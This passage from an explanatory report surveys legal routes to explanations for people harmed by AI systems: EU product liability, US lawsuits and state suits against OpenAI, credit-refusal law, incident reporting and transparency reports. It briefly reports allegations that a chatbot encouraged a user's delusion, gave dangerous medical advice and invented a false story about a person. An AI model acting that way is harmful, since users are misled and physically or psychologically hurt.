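The user who stopped taking his medicine has no right to an explanation under the laws above, but he may be able to get one by suing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, but only for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

A claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A saved conversation and a doctor's report would help. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that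 it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

Companies usually have an incentive to keep quiet, but these rules make a company more likely to lose a case if it can't or won't explain its system. They cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could include a delusion like Brooks's. They don't cover damage to reputation or a refused loan.

It is also unclear whether courts will treat a chatbot as defective because it gives bad advice. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU court held that a newspaper containing dangerous health advice was not a defective product. A claimant could answer that a newspaper only carries its columnist's advice, whereas a chatbot generates advice as part of its function.

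### Suing in the United States

In American lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Brooks's lawyers could ask for test results, internal messages and records of his chats that he could never obtain as a customer. Judges often order both sides to keep such material confidential, and a settlement can end the case before any of it comes out at trial. Other users may therefore never learn what caused the harm, even if the claimant's lawyers and experts know.

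State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Euronews' *US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT safety amid IPO push* (2026). Eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

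These suits could produce better explanations than an individual could obtain, since a state has lawyers and can investigate a pattern across many users. But the information goes to the attorneys general, and users will see only what appears in public filings, at trial or in the terms of a settlement.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the loan applicant has a stronger legal claim to an explanation than the other two people. Federal law requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for turning someone down, either with the refusal or on request. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the implementing rules, a lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

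A lender that relies on generated text would therefore have to work out which facts led to the refusal. Vredenburgh treats credit as something people are entitled to, which in her view justifies explaining every refusal. Another advantage of the law is that the explanation goes straight to the person who needs it. But the list of reasons can still be incomplete, and an applicant who deals with every reason given may be refused again for one that was left out, as the housing example showed.

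### Reports to regulators

Some laws require companies to report serious failures whether or not anyone sues. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents, including death and serious harm to a person's health, and about possible corrective measures. This duty took effect in August 2025, but the office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Providers of high-risk systems have a parallel duty to report to national authorities, which is subject to the same doubt about dates as Article 86.

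The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and give it access to them. The office can fine a company for giving false or incomplete information. It may use what it learns only to enforce the act, but it must publish its decisions, including the company's name and the main findings. An affected person could quote such a decision in a complaint.

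California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has a much higher threshold. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must report to a suitable authority within 24 hours. None of the three cases would normally qualify. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

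| Route | Who receives the information | Which of the three cases it could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU product liability | The claimant and the court | Harmful advice |
| US lawsuits | The claimant's lawyers and experts, sometimes the public | Any, if the person has grounds to sue |
| Suits by US states | The attorney general, sometimes the public | Mainly harmful advice |
| US credit law | The applicant | Loan refusal |
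| EU incident reports | The AI Office or a national authority | Harmful advice, if the injury is serious |
| California incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | None, normally |

### Transparency reports

Public reports could reach people who never sue or complain. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues proposed that AI developers publish such reports on a fixed schedule, just as social media companies regularly report on the content they remove.

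EU law may soon require something similar of ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported on 31 August that the chatbot would face additional obligations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The act's strictest tier requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their services, submit to independent audits and publish reports on the results. Companies normally have four months to comply, so these duties had probably not begun by early December.

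Holmen can't find out from an overall risk assessment where the story about him came from. It would be more useful if OpenAI also published how many complaints it received about false statements, how long it took to answer them, how often it found a cause, and how often the same falsehood came back after a correction. With those figures, someone in his position could decide whether to write to the company first or go directly to a regulator.
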